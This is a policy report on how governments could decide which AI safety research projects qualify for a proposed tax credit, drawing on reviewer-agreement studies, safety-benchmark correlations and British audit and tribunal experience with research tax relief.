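# Certifying borderline AI safety research for tax credits: audits, advance rulings and technical agencies

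## What would be certified, and who could decide

A research tax credit reduces a company's tax bill in return for spending on research. The usual justification is that research benefits many people besides the company that pays for it, so companies would otherwise do too little. This reasoning applies well to AI safety research, meaning work to make AI systems secure, understandable and unlikely to cause serious harm. Since 2025, American authors have made two main proposals for a credit specifically for this research. No such credit appears to be in force anywhere.

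If a legislature did pass a tax credit for AI safety research, somebody would have to decide which projects qualify. This would be hard because much of what AI companies do in the name of safety also improves their products. Some governments that already run research credits audit doubtful claims afterwards. Others let a company ask the tax authority for a ruling in advance, or send the question to a research ministry or agency. In a few schemes, officials divide a fixed amount of credits on the advice of a technical agency, a public body outside the tax authority that employs or hires scientists to judge projects.

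### How a research credit works

A tax deduction lowers the profit that the government taxes, while a credit lowers the tax itself. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, a $100 deduction saves a company $21 and a $100 credit saves it $100. American companies get both for research. *Bad breaks*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, explains that the deduction dates from 1954 and covers costs such as the wages of a scientist working on a new drug formula. Congress added the credit in 1981.

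Qualifying expenditure is the spending that the law allows to count towards the credit. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), it includes researchers' wages, materials used directly in the work and 65% of the price of contract research, but generally not equipment or buildings. The regular version of the credit has a headline rate of 20%, which applies only to spending above a base amount. Because the base must be at least half of the current year's spending, nearly every company using this version receives about 10% of its qualifying spending. A simpler alternative has a headline rate of 14% and is worth about 8%. The Service puts the average at 8.2%. Congress's tax estimators still expect the credit to cost $188.9 billion over the fiscal years 2025 to 2029.

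Under self-assessment, a company decides which of its projects were research, calculates the credit from their costs and claims it on its tax return. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, normally accepts the figure and may audit it later. This is cheap to run where the line between research and other work is clear. Where the line is vague, the company makes the first judgment on its own claim, and often the only one. An older Congressional Research Service report, *Federal Research Tax Credit*, lists disputes over the IRS's handling of the credit among the credit's main policy problems.

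### Two proposals for an AI safety credit

The more detailed of the two public designs comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group. Axios reported that in March 2025 the group began pressing Republicans in Congress to put the credit into that year's budget package. The law Congress passed restored the immediate deduction for research costs but left out the AI credit. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters about a related idea, a tax break for companies whose models pass an independent security audit (*Will either the U.S. or UK enact a law granting tax incentives*, 2025). It noted that no such bill had got beyond a proposal.

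Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* sets the credit at 25% of qualifying investment and would end it after ten years. Eight fields of research would qualify: AI security, alignment with human values, robustness and fail-safe mechanisms, transparency, governance, data privacy, fairness, and collaboration between humans and AI. To claim the credit, a company would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and keep a public policy on how it manages the risks of its models.

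The memo is brief on who judges eligibility. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and "may consult with NIST, the FTC, and other relevant agencies" when they set definitions and eligibility requirements. NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) is the government's measurement and standards laboratory, and the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission) polices competition and consumer protection. The consultation is optional and concerns the writing of the rules. The memo does not provide for NIST scientists to review individual companies' projects. By default, a company would assess the eligibility of a doubtful project itself, as it would for any other, and an IRS examiner would review the project only if the IRS chose to audit.

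The group offers one outside check. Leaving US regulations aside, Haykel argues in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, that the published findings would let third parties assess whether the scheme was producing meaningful research.

That would help more with judging the credit as a whole than with judging a single claim, because a paper reports what researchers found but seldom what the work cost or what else the company used it for.

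Haykel also gives a worked example, but it is unclear whether the incentive in it is a credit or a deduction. A fictional developer called Matrix has $1 billion of income before tax and $40 million of qualifying investment, which at a 25% rate gives $10 million. A credit would cut Matrix's tax bill by the full $10 million. But Haykel calls the $10 million the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, which makes it a deduction, worth $2.1 million at a 21% tax rate. Congress might also apply an existing rule that makes a company that keeps its full research deduction accept a research credit 21% smaller, which would reduce Matrix's credit to $7.9 million.

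| How the $10 million works | Matrix's tax without it | Matrix's tax with it | Saving | Saving as a share of $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a credit | $210 million | $200 million | $10 million | 25% |
| As a credit, with the existing 21% reduction | $210 million | $202.1 million | $7.9 million | 19.75% |
| As tax-exempt income | $210 million | $207.9 million | $2.1 million | 5.25% |

On the last reading, the new incentive would be worth 5.25%, less than the ordinary research credit's average of 8.2%. The memo's phrase "25 percent tax credit" fits the first reading much better. Haykel adds that for developers running at a loss, who have no tax bill to reduce, the credit could be refundable, meaning the government pays it in cash, or the company could sell or transfer it.

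The other proposal is *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), in which the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, and that a tax credit can make safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable. They combine a credit for safety research with incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and they would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) names the American tax credit for rare-disease drugs as the model.

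Arbel says the most serious objection to the idea is that safety work is hard to tell from general capability work, and that the article designs "attestation and audit mechanisms" to deal with this. An attestation is a signed statement that something is true. If a company's own officer signs it, it adds little to self-assessment except someone to hold responsible. An attestation from an outside body is closer to a certificate, which is a technical agency's written finding that a described project meets the technical test. Arbel's essay mentions an "attestation body" that would keep a public safety leaderboard, which suggests an outside body, though the leaderboard is a separate idea from the credit.

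*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, a 2025 draft of the article, relied more plainly on the tax authority. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed it, the draft would start with broad but verifiable categories of spending, such as alignment research and testing against attacks, and refine them as the field matured. The draft also acknowledged that tax officials might lack the expertise to evaluate AI claims and could need retraining or outside experts. According to a machine-generated summary of the draft, the IRS would draw on its experience with research claims, require detailed safety documentation and use industry benchmarks.

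For a research credit, an official has to classify a project, which may have failed, produced no product, or served several purposes at once. Customer incentives would instead require an official to certify a product by testing how the finished system behaves.

### Three borderline projects

A claim is borderline if informed reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the project is eligible. Three invented projects show how such claims arise. Suppose Matrix runs all three and spends $4 million of its $40 million on each. If the credit is a true 25% credit, $1 million depends on each eligibility decision.

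Project A is an interpretability tool, software for examining a model's internal computations to work out why it gives the answers it does. Matrix's safety team builds it to look for signs of deception. It is also good at finding bugs in training, and fixing them produces a more capable model for the same money.

Project B is a training method that reduces harmful answers. Users also rate the resulting model more highly, so Matrix would have had a commercial reason to develop the method even if nobody there cared about harm.

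Project C is an automated system for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Matrix spends part of the money building the tool and the rest running it before each release.

All three projects fit easily within the eight fields that Americans for Responsible Innovation lists. Project A is transparency research, Project B is alignment, and Project C is security or robustness. The list is expansive, as Haykel says, so the Treasury would have to settle which projects qualify through definitions it wrote later.

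The ordinary research credit gives only partial guidance. Under the federal regulation in the eCFR, experimentation has a qualifying purpose if it relates to new or improved function, performance, reliability or quality. Projects A and B could meet that test whether their aim was safety or sales, so examiners have had no reason to ask which it was. Under a safety credit, the answer would decide whether the projects qualified. Project C raises a problem that already exists under the ordinary credit, because the IRS excludes ordinary testing or inspection of products for quality control from research costs. Building a new attack system looks like research, but running it for the tenth time looks more like inspection, although a tenth run against a new kind of model may well find attacks that nobody had seen.

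Arbel doubts that companies would abuse the credit much. Arbel argues that their incentives to invest in capabilities are already saturated, so it would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially at some risk to their reputation. This is a fair answer to the worry about diversion, but it does not address Projects A and B, where Matrix diverts nothing. In those projects, Matrix does work it might have done anyway, accurately describes it as safety research, and collects $2 million.

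The condition that spending must rise each year could make a single borderline project worth far more than $1 million. Haykel's example applies the 25% rate to the whole $40 million, so the condition seems to work as a threshold, with companies that meet it earning credit on all their safety spending. Suppose Matrix had $37 million of undisputed safety spending last year. If an examiner strikes out Project B, this year's total falls to $36 million, and Matrix misses the threshold and loses the entire $10 million credit. Congress could avoid this by paying only on the increase, but the Congressional Research Service judges that the ordinary credit has tried to reward only additional research and has not succeeded.

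### When to decide, and who decides

A government can review a project before the work starts, before the company files its claim, after the claim but before payment, or after payment. Pre-approval means any official decision on eligibility made before the claim is filed, so it covers the first two. Later reviews have more evidence to draw on. Before work starts on Project A, the reviewer has only a plan and a stated purpose. Two years later, the reviewer can examine a working tool and records of who uses it, which might show that training engineers open it far more often than the safety team does.

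Waiting also weakens the incentive. Arbel wants the credit to influence a research director who is deciding where to put the next team of engineers. If that director sees an even chance that an auditor will later refuse Project A, the expected value of the $1 million credit falls to $500,000, before any penalties or advisers' fees, and the 25% credit is in effect a 12.5% credit. Early approval restores most of the lost value, and early refusal lets Matrix plan without the money. But an early decision relies on the company's own description of its research, which may change, so somebody still has to check afterwards that Matrix did what it described. One early ruling might not be enough for Project C, because its balance between building and routine running changes from year to year.

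If the government mistakenly doubts a project before paying the credit, the company faces a delay. After payment, the government has to recover any credit paid for a project that does not qualify, and a small company that received a refundable credit in cash may have already spent it.

Choosing who decides is difficult because a claim raises both a technical question (whether Project A counts as safety research) and an accounting one (whether Matrix really spent $4 million on it). A tax authority can demand payroll records and knows how to read them, but it may have nobody who can follow an interpretability paper. A technical agency usually has people who can follow the paper but lacks the power to demand payroll records and the expertise to read them. The tax authority might therefore hire its own scientists, accept a technical agency's certificate and check only the costs, or leave the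 technical ruling to a research ministry. Even a sound certificate for Project A would not establish that the engineers on the timesheets had worked on it.

Who decides and when they decide are separate choices. A tax authority can rule before the work begins, and a technical agency can advise an auditor years after it ends. Americans for Responsible Innovation names the Treasury and the IRS as decision-makers but does not say when they would decide. Under ordinary American practice, that means an audit after payment, if there is one at all. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel pair attestation with audit, so that somebody vouches for the work and somebody can check it later. If the attestation has to come from outside the company, their scheme needs an institution with scientists who can provide it.

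## Asking a question that reviewers can answer consistently

A certificate's reliability depends on the question reviewers are asked. Suppose a technical agency sends Project B, Matrix's training method for reducing harmful answers, to two reviewers and asks whether it is AI safety research. One answers no, because the method is a small variation on published work. The other answers yes, because the method makes the model less harmful, and never considers whether it is new. Even if they agree on all the facts, the reviewers reach different answers because they interpreted the question differently.

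An agency can avoid this by splitting eligibility into three questions:

1. Is the work research? That is, did the team face a technical problem that a competent specialist could not have solved with existing knowledge, and did it investigate the problem systematically?
2. Does the work serve safety? That is, does it try to detect, measure or reduce a risk that the law covers?
3. How much of the company's spending belongs to the work?

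The legislature would have to settle the exact wording. Canada's tax authority already puts a version of the first question to its own scientists.

A technical agency's scientists are suited to judging whether the work is research and whether it serves safety. A tax authority is suited to tracing the spending because it has access to payroll records, but it first needs to know where the project begins and ends. A useful certificate would therefore list the pieces of work it covers, their dates and the activities it leaves out. For example, an accountant could match timesheets to "designing and testing the deception detector, March to November", but could do little with "Matrix's interpretability programme".

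### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree. This can mislead when nearly every answer is the same, because two reviewers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time even if they choose their refusals at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

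Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each kept the same approval rate but chose which projects to approve at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly call 0.41 to 0.60 moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement.

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 projects and split on 16 of them:

| Approvals by each reviewer | Both approve | Both refuse | Split | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
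|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |
| 90 | 82 | 2 | 16 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |

In the lower row, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. Of the 18 projects that at least one reviewer would refuse, both would refuse only two. Kappa can seem too low when one answer dominates, so some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that falls less in such cases.

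### When two committees read the same papers

The best evidence on how far AI researchers agree about each other's work comes from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit an experiment they ran as its programme chairs in 2014. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43 (26%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. These counts give a kappa of 0.33.

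*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Kappa was again about 0.34. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27%.

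Eligibility should be somewhat easier to judge. Conference reviewers compare papers for a limited number of places and have to decide how important each one is, while a certifier has no quota and need not consider whether a project is brilliant. However, conferences also receive many plainly weak papers, which are easy to agree on, whereas the claims here are all borderline. When the 2021 chairs asked senior reviewers about the split decisions, in 48% of the responses they said the paper could have gone either way. Some reviewers had also marked decisions as close at the time, and counting those near misses as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. An agency could let its reviewers mark cases as close and send those to another reader.

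Part of the trouble at NeurIPS was that reviewers were asked to give each paper a single overall score. After adjusting for reviewers who were generally harsh or lenient, Cortes and Lawrence found that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. They suspected that reviewers weighted rigour, originality, clarity and significance differently, and recommended scoring these separately and combining the scores by an agreed rule. In their simulations, adding reviewers also made decisions more consistent, but each extra reviewer helped less than the last.

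Some evidence suggests that reviewers answer narrower questions more consistently. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged comments by human and AI reviewers on papers in Nature-family journals. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a comment was correct and 88% on whether it had enough evidence, but only 60% on how significant it was. The gap is slightly exaggerated because the first two questions had two possible answers and significance had three. Of two measures that adjust for chance agreement, kappa was low for all three questions, at 0.31 or less, while AC1 was above 0.8 for the first two and 0.44 for significance.

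An open-ended question can get much less consistent answers. NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 could flag any paper they thought needed an ethics review. Of the 882 papers that two committees both reviewed, one committee's reviewers flagged 23 and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on 96% of the papers, but kappa was only 0.11.

### Agreement on what counts as safety

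No published experiment appears to have had two panels of experts classify the same AI safety projects. The closest work classified published papers, mostly using language models. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used one family of models to classify 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract, then used a model from another family to classify samples of them again. The two sets of classifications agreed closely on whether a paper was about AI safety or ethics (kappa 0.89). They agreed less on whether that concern was at least an equal goal of the paper or only a side note (kappa 0.46, although raw agreement was 85% and AC1 was 0.79).

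Projects A and B depend on that harder judgment. Any reviewer can see that an interpretability tool relates to safety, but it is much less clear whether safety is the main purpose, an equal purpose or a side benefit.

Human experts might agree less than these models did. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot in astronomy, people and language models labelled research questions with categories such as "answered" and "not addressed". The raters had step-by-step decision procedures and worked examples, but kappa between the human readers was 0.17. Every pair of models agreed more than any human agreed with a model. The evidence suggested that the categories themselves were the problem, because they left too much to the raters' judgement.

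Reviewers agree more when the category is concrete. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators read 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75 on whether a response included "model safety engineering" and 0.58 on the vaguer "safety decision frameworks".

Reviewers also need to know how broad the field is. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted 383 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies, including work on systems already in use. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which covered only technical work done before release, found 80 from three companies. Differences in companies, dates and definitions each explain some of the gap. Roytburg and Miller (2025), who included robustness and explainability in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards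 Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, likewise found more safety papers than Silva and Oduro. If the law leaves the scope open, two careful reviewers can start from different definitions and disagree about the same project.

One way to get consistent answers is to judge research by its stated purpose. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) left out papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. This works reasonably well for papers written without a tax credit in mind, but a company with $1 million at stake would soon learn to state whatever motivation qualified. Cortes and Lawrence warn against this kind of reliability, noting that two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly but make worthless decisions.

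### Whether benchmarks can settle the matter

Scores on many safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of some safety property, rise when a model simply becomes more capable. If an agency used these scores to replace some of the reviewers' judgment, it could mistake a general capability gain from Matrix's method for a safety improvement.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They combined twelve tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into a single capability score for each model, using principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they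 are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The results below are for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
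| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability or computing power, so a company could present a more capable model as a safety advance, which they called safetywashing. They also found that plausible arguments about which areas were distinct from capability were often wrong. The choice of formula mattered too. One common measure of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had only 20.1%.

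The models in that study are now old, but later work supports the point about formulas. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of its benchmarks asks a model to pick out unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a standard knowledge test, but accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. The correlation for safe records had been 0.85 with the first nine models, so a correlation from a handful of models may mean little. Under the benchmark's official formula, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

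Other recent work suggests that capability has less to do with how a model chooses to behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between general quality and safety. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight agents that operate phones. General performance strongly predicted whether an agent managed to do anything relevant at a risky moment (0.91), but only weakly predicted whether it then chose the safe action (0.24). In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), language ability correlated with cultural sensitivity at 0.84 across ten models and ten languages, but this fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages.

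Safety may not be a single measurable property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that three separate abilities best fit the scores of 134 models on eight benchmarks. One of these, strictness in refusing requests, was almost unrelated to the ability measured by TruthfulQA. A reviewer therefore needs to know which risk a project addresses before deciding whether a score is relevant.

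These correlations describe benchmarks across many models, so they cannot prove or disprove a claim about a single project. Comparing the same model with and without the new method is more informative, especially if the comparison includes capability scores. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have often neglected such controls. An agency could require them.

### Applying the questions to Projects A, B and C

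Project A, the interpretability tool, probably counts as research if existing tools could not detect the signs of deception that Matrix was looking for. To judge whether it serves safety, a reviewer could check whether the team tested it for that purpose, for example by training a model to deceive and seeing whether the tool detected it. That evidence would still count if the tool also found ordinary bugs. Benchmarks offer little help here, because *Safetywashing* left out transparency for lack of established tests. The certificate could cover the cost of building and testing the tool and exclude the hours that engineers later spend using it to improve training.

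Whether Project B is research depends on how far the method departs from known ones, since adjusting the settings of a published technique may involve no real uncertainty. The best evidence that it serves safety would be fewer harmful answers from the same starting model with little change in general ability. The reviewer should also check that the model has not simply begun to refuse harmless requests. Better user ratings would not show that the project serves safety, because people tend to prefer more capable models whether or not they are safer.

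Reviewers can establish from such evidence that Project B has both a safety benefit and a commercial one, but they cannot reliably tell whether Matrix would have done the work without the credit, or which benefit mattered more to its managers. An accountant also cannot divide an hour of programming that served both purposes. The law would have to specify whether to count all of that hour, a fixed share or none of it, and the tax authority could then apply the rule.

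Project C, the automated red-teaming system, clearly serves safety, but its research is hard to separate from its routine runs. A later run could still qualify if the team set out to learn something specific, such as whether the attacks still work on a new type of model. The agency would have to describe in the certificate which work counts as research, and the tax authority would use that description to sort the wages and computing bills.

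### What the evidence file should hold

With no AI safety credit in force, no official list of documents exists. The three questions suggest five items.

| Document | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Research plan, dated before the work began | What the team wanted to learn, and which risk it had in mind, before it knew what else the results would be good for |
| Hypothesis, with the result that would have counted against it | Whether there was a real technical uncertainty |
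| Rejected alternatives, with reasons | Whether known methods would have been enough |
| Results, including failures and before-and-after scores on the same model | Whether the team carried out the investigation, and whether any safety gain went beyond a general improvement |
| Uses in products and in training other models, with dates | Where research ended and ordinary use began |

A failed project can have an excellent file, since the results only need to show that the team investigated what it said it would. Of the items in the file, a company has most reason to keep the list of product uses short, so that list should come from access logs where possible rather than the safety team's memory. Payroll and computing records would go to the tax authority under the same project names and dates as the certificate.

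The plan is most useful if nobody can rewrite it later. Matrix could file a copy with the agency when work starts, even if the agency reads it only once there is a claim. Reviewers should give little weight to which team did the work. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it.

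Before the credit opens, the agency could test its questions by giving two panels the same real or realistic files and calculating kappa separately for whether the work is research and whether it serves safety. The files should include many projects that ought to fail, because kappa is hard to interpret when nearly everything passes. If the panels agreed on what was research but not on what served safety, the agency would know to rewrite the safety question. After the credit opens, it could keep sending a sample of real claims to two panels. When NeurIPS did this with a tenth of its submissions in 2021, the reviewing workload rose by about 10%.

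## Auditing after the claim: British and American experience

Britain and the United States both let a company decide first whether its research qualifies, and officials can challenge that decision later. The British system is better documented. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, has audited random samples of research claims and published estimates of how much relief it should not have paid. No comparable estimate appears to exist for the American credit.

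### How HMRC handles a claim

A British company files its claim with its corporation tax return. Some companies must tell HMRC beforehand that they intend to claim. Every claimant must also submit an additional information form, introduced in 2023, that describes its projects and names any tax agent it used. The relief cost £8.0 billion in 2025–26, according to HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

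HMRC's consultation document *R&D tax relief advance clearances* (2025) describes how claims are handled. Automated checks score every claim for risk. HMRC pays most claims without questions and selects the rest for a compliance check, the British term for an audit. A caseworker then asks for evidence and allows, reduces or rejects the claim. The company can ask HMRC to review the decision and can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, the court that normally hears tax disputes first. A few small companies ask for advance assurance, HMRC's voluntary pre-approval, but for nearly all others, no official looks at the research before the company claims.

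The process is quick for companies that avoid a check. In 2025–26, HMRC dealt with 89% of claims for payable credits within 40 days.

HMRC tries to open checks before paying a claim, but it opens some afterwards. It generally has 12 months from the date of the claim to open one. If it finds errors, it can usually look back as far as four years, and in the worst cases 20.

Checking one year's claim can lead HMRC to challenge an earlier one, as happened to Realbuzz, which runs online entry systems for events such as the London Marathon. The company claimed about £335,000 of relief in March 2021, and HMRC let the deadline for checking that claim pass. HMRC did check the following year's claim, which included several of the same software projects, and rejected it entirely in March 2023. In June 2023, 26 months after the first claim, it issued an assessment to disallow that one too. The First-tier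 Tribunal's *Realbuzz Group LTD v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) records this history. A company can challenge such a late assessment by arguing, as Realbuzz did, that an officer should have spotted the problem in time from the information already available.

AI safety projects that run for several years would face the same risk. If an auditor refused the third-year claim for Project C, Matrix's automated red-teaming system, the tax authority would have an obvious reason to re-examine the claims for the first two years.

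### What random checks found

A tax authority that checks only suspicious claims cannot tell how many of the others are wrong. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* acknowledges that the authority's understanding of the problem was incomplete until it began a mandatory random enquiry programme. Caseworkers now examine randomly chosen claims from small and medium-sized companies.

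The first results of the random checks were much worse than HMRC had expected. HMRC had estimated error and fraud in 2020–21 at 3.6% of the relief. After the checks it raised the figure to 16.7%, according to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. About half of the claims contained at least some error.

| Year | Error and fraud, share of relief | Value | Basis |
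|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | £1.13 billion | Random enquiries |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion | Random enquiries |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million | Random enquiries |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £493 million | Random enquiries |
| 2024–25 | 5.3% | £442 million | Projection |
| 2025–26 | 5.3% | £475 million | Projection |

The 2021–22 figure comes from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025), and the later ones from HMRC's 2025–26 accounts. HMRC made the projections by applying the 2023–24 results to later spending and making assumptions about the effect of recent rule changes. It will probably not have a measured figure for 2025–26 until its 2028–29 accounts.

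For the 2023–24 estimate, HMRC drew a random sample of 350 claims filed between November 2023 and February 2024. It sampled high-value claims more heavily because earlier rounds had found more error in them. By the time HMRC made the estimate, caseworkers had finished 334 checks and found at least some spending that did not qualify in 109 of them (33%). HMRC added an allowance for errors that caseworkers might have missed. For large companies, experienced caseworkers reviewed 106 claims on paper, and HMRC put error and fraud at 1.3%. In earlier years it had based the large-company figure on assumptions.

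The trend is less certain than it appears in the table. HMRC's range for the 2023–24 error rate is 3.8% to 11.1%. In the scheme for small and medium-sized companies, the rate fell from 14.7% to 11.1%, but the change was not statistically significant. About half of the overall fall from 9.9% to 6.4% came from spending moving from that scheme to one with a much lower error rate. The cash figure for 2023–24 may also be too high, because HMRC has since cut its estimate of that year's total relief from £7.7 billion to £6.9 billion.

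"Error and fraud" includes overstated costs on genuine projects as well as claims for ineligible ones. In one sample, though, almost one in three claims failed completely because the company had done no qualifying research, the business news site notltd reported in *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*. HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of the claims it sampled and concluded that most of the problem had other causes. TaxWatch's *The SME R&D tax relief scheme* disputes that conclusion, citing whistleblowers and an inquiry by a House of Lords committee.

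A more basic limit for borderline claims is that the estimates depend on the judgment of HMRC's caseworkers. If a caseworker wrongly rejected an AI project in the sample, HMRC would count the money as the company's error unless somebody corrected the decision first. HMRC adjusts for errors that caseworkers miss, but describes no matching adjustment for wrongful refusals in its accounts. The estimates therefore give a fair idea of how much bad claiming gets through self-assessment, but they cannot show how often auditors misjudge difficult science.

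### More checks, and who carries them out

HMRC responded to the losses by expanding its research compliance staff from around 100 people in 2020–21 to more than 500 by March 2025. The share of claims it checked rose from 10% in 2022–23 to 17% in 2023–24.

The number of claims by small and medium-sized companies also fell, from 71,905 for 2021–22 to 55,325 for 2022–23, a drop of 23%. Many of the missing claims may have been bad ones. But the Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body for tax advisers, warned that HMRC's approach was also deterring eligible companies, according to GrantTree, a firm that advises on research claims. The Institute objected in particular to HMRC removing claims from some tax returns without giving the companies a chance to prove they were eligible.

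Companies and advisers also complained repeatedly, in the 110 written responses to the 2025 consultation, that HMRC's caseworkers did not understand the science. HMRC's *Research and development tax relief advance clearances* (2025) summarises these responses. Many came from firms that prepare claims for a living and so have an interest in gentler audits. But HMRC accepted that there were concerns about its ability to understand complex or emerging research, and pointed to a new panel of six independent experts in fields such as AI, life sciences and advanced manufacturing.

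The panel advises HMRC on guidance and on the latest research in each sector, but it does not assess individual claims. It could help HMRC write a rule about interpretability tools, for instance, though a caseworker would still have to decide whether Matrix's Project A met it.

Some claimants have wondered whether people were reading their claims. Thomas Elsbury, co-founder of a research tax consultancy, asked HMRC in 2023 whether its compliance team used large language models, and HMRC withheld the information. In 2025 a tribunal ordered it to say whether it had used generative AI to assess claims, according to ACCA's *Landmark ruling goes against HMRC* (2025).

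### Proving a technical dispute: Get Onbord

When HMRC and a company cannot agree, the tribunal applies government guidelines on what counts as research. The project must seek an advance in the overall state of science or technology, not just in the company's own knowledge. It must also involve an uncertainty that a "competent professional working in the field" could not readily resolve.

Get Onbord Ltd built an AI system for the identity and risk checks that banks run on new customers. Its advisers said the aim was to do better than human analysts while meeting all the legal requirements. HMRC rejected the claim, saying that the company's use of AI, algorithms and data "may have been novel and difficult to achieve" but had not advanced any technology, according to Greene in *What does it take to prove an R&D tax relief claim*. RandDTax's *GOL's R&D Tax Credit Claim vs HMRC's Claim Denial*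 (2024), written by a claims adviser who sides with the company, reports that HMRC also argued that similar products already existed, that the company had combined existing tools such as open-source code libraries and ChatGPT, and that automating a manual process was not an advance.

Much AI safety work would be open to similar objections. Matrix's red-teaming system, for example, would almost certainly use existing models and published code.

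The company's main witness was Mr Cahill, a former director who had spent more than 25 years building models for investment banks. He had no formal qualifications in software development but had written code, and the tribunal accepted him as a competent professional. HMRC's witness was Mr Umar, the officer in charge of the case. He had no technology experience, had never dealt with a software claim before and did not know the credentials of the in-house software staff who had advised him. The tribunal found him honest but said his evidence was "of no real help", according to ICAEW's *Software company wins R&D tax relief case* (2024).

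The company had to prove its case on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). But the tribunal held that once a company produces enough evidence, HMRC must answer with evidence of its own. Get Onbord had produced enough, and HMRC had no effective reply. The tribunal also held that the components of a project need not all be new, because under the guidelines an appreciable improvement to an existing process can count as research.

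The decision does not bind other tribunals, and it depended heavily on who gave evidence. Neither Cahill nor Umar was an independent specialist. If HMRC had called a software engineer who knew the field, the same project might not have qualified.

The win also came late. Get Onbord had gone into compulsory liquidation in October 2023, according to Kingsley Napley's *Get Onbord Limited* (2024). The tribunal heard the appeal in January 2024 and decided it that July. Whatever caused the liquidation, the company could no longer use the result to plan its research.

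In a later case, by contrast, the tribunal dismissed an appeal by Beer Express, a drinks wholesaler that had claimed for projects including AI-enabled demand forecasting and a new beer. The appeal failed in May 2026 because the company had no evidence from a competent professional. According to Ross Martin's *Proof absent as alcohol wholesaler loses R&D claim*, the tribunal did not rely on vague reports by an advisory firm that nobody could reach once HMRC challenged the claims. The accountancy firm Menzies adds in *Beer Express v HMRC* that the company did not adequately explain the existing state of the technology, the algorithms it had developed or how they went beyond what was already available.

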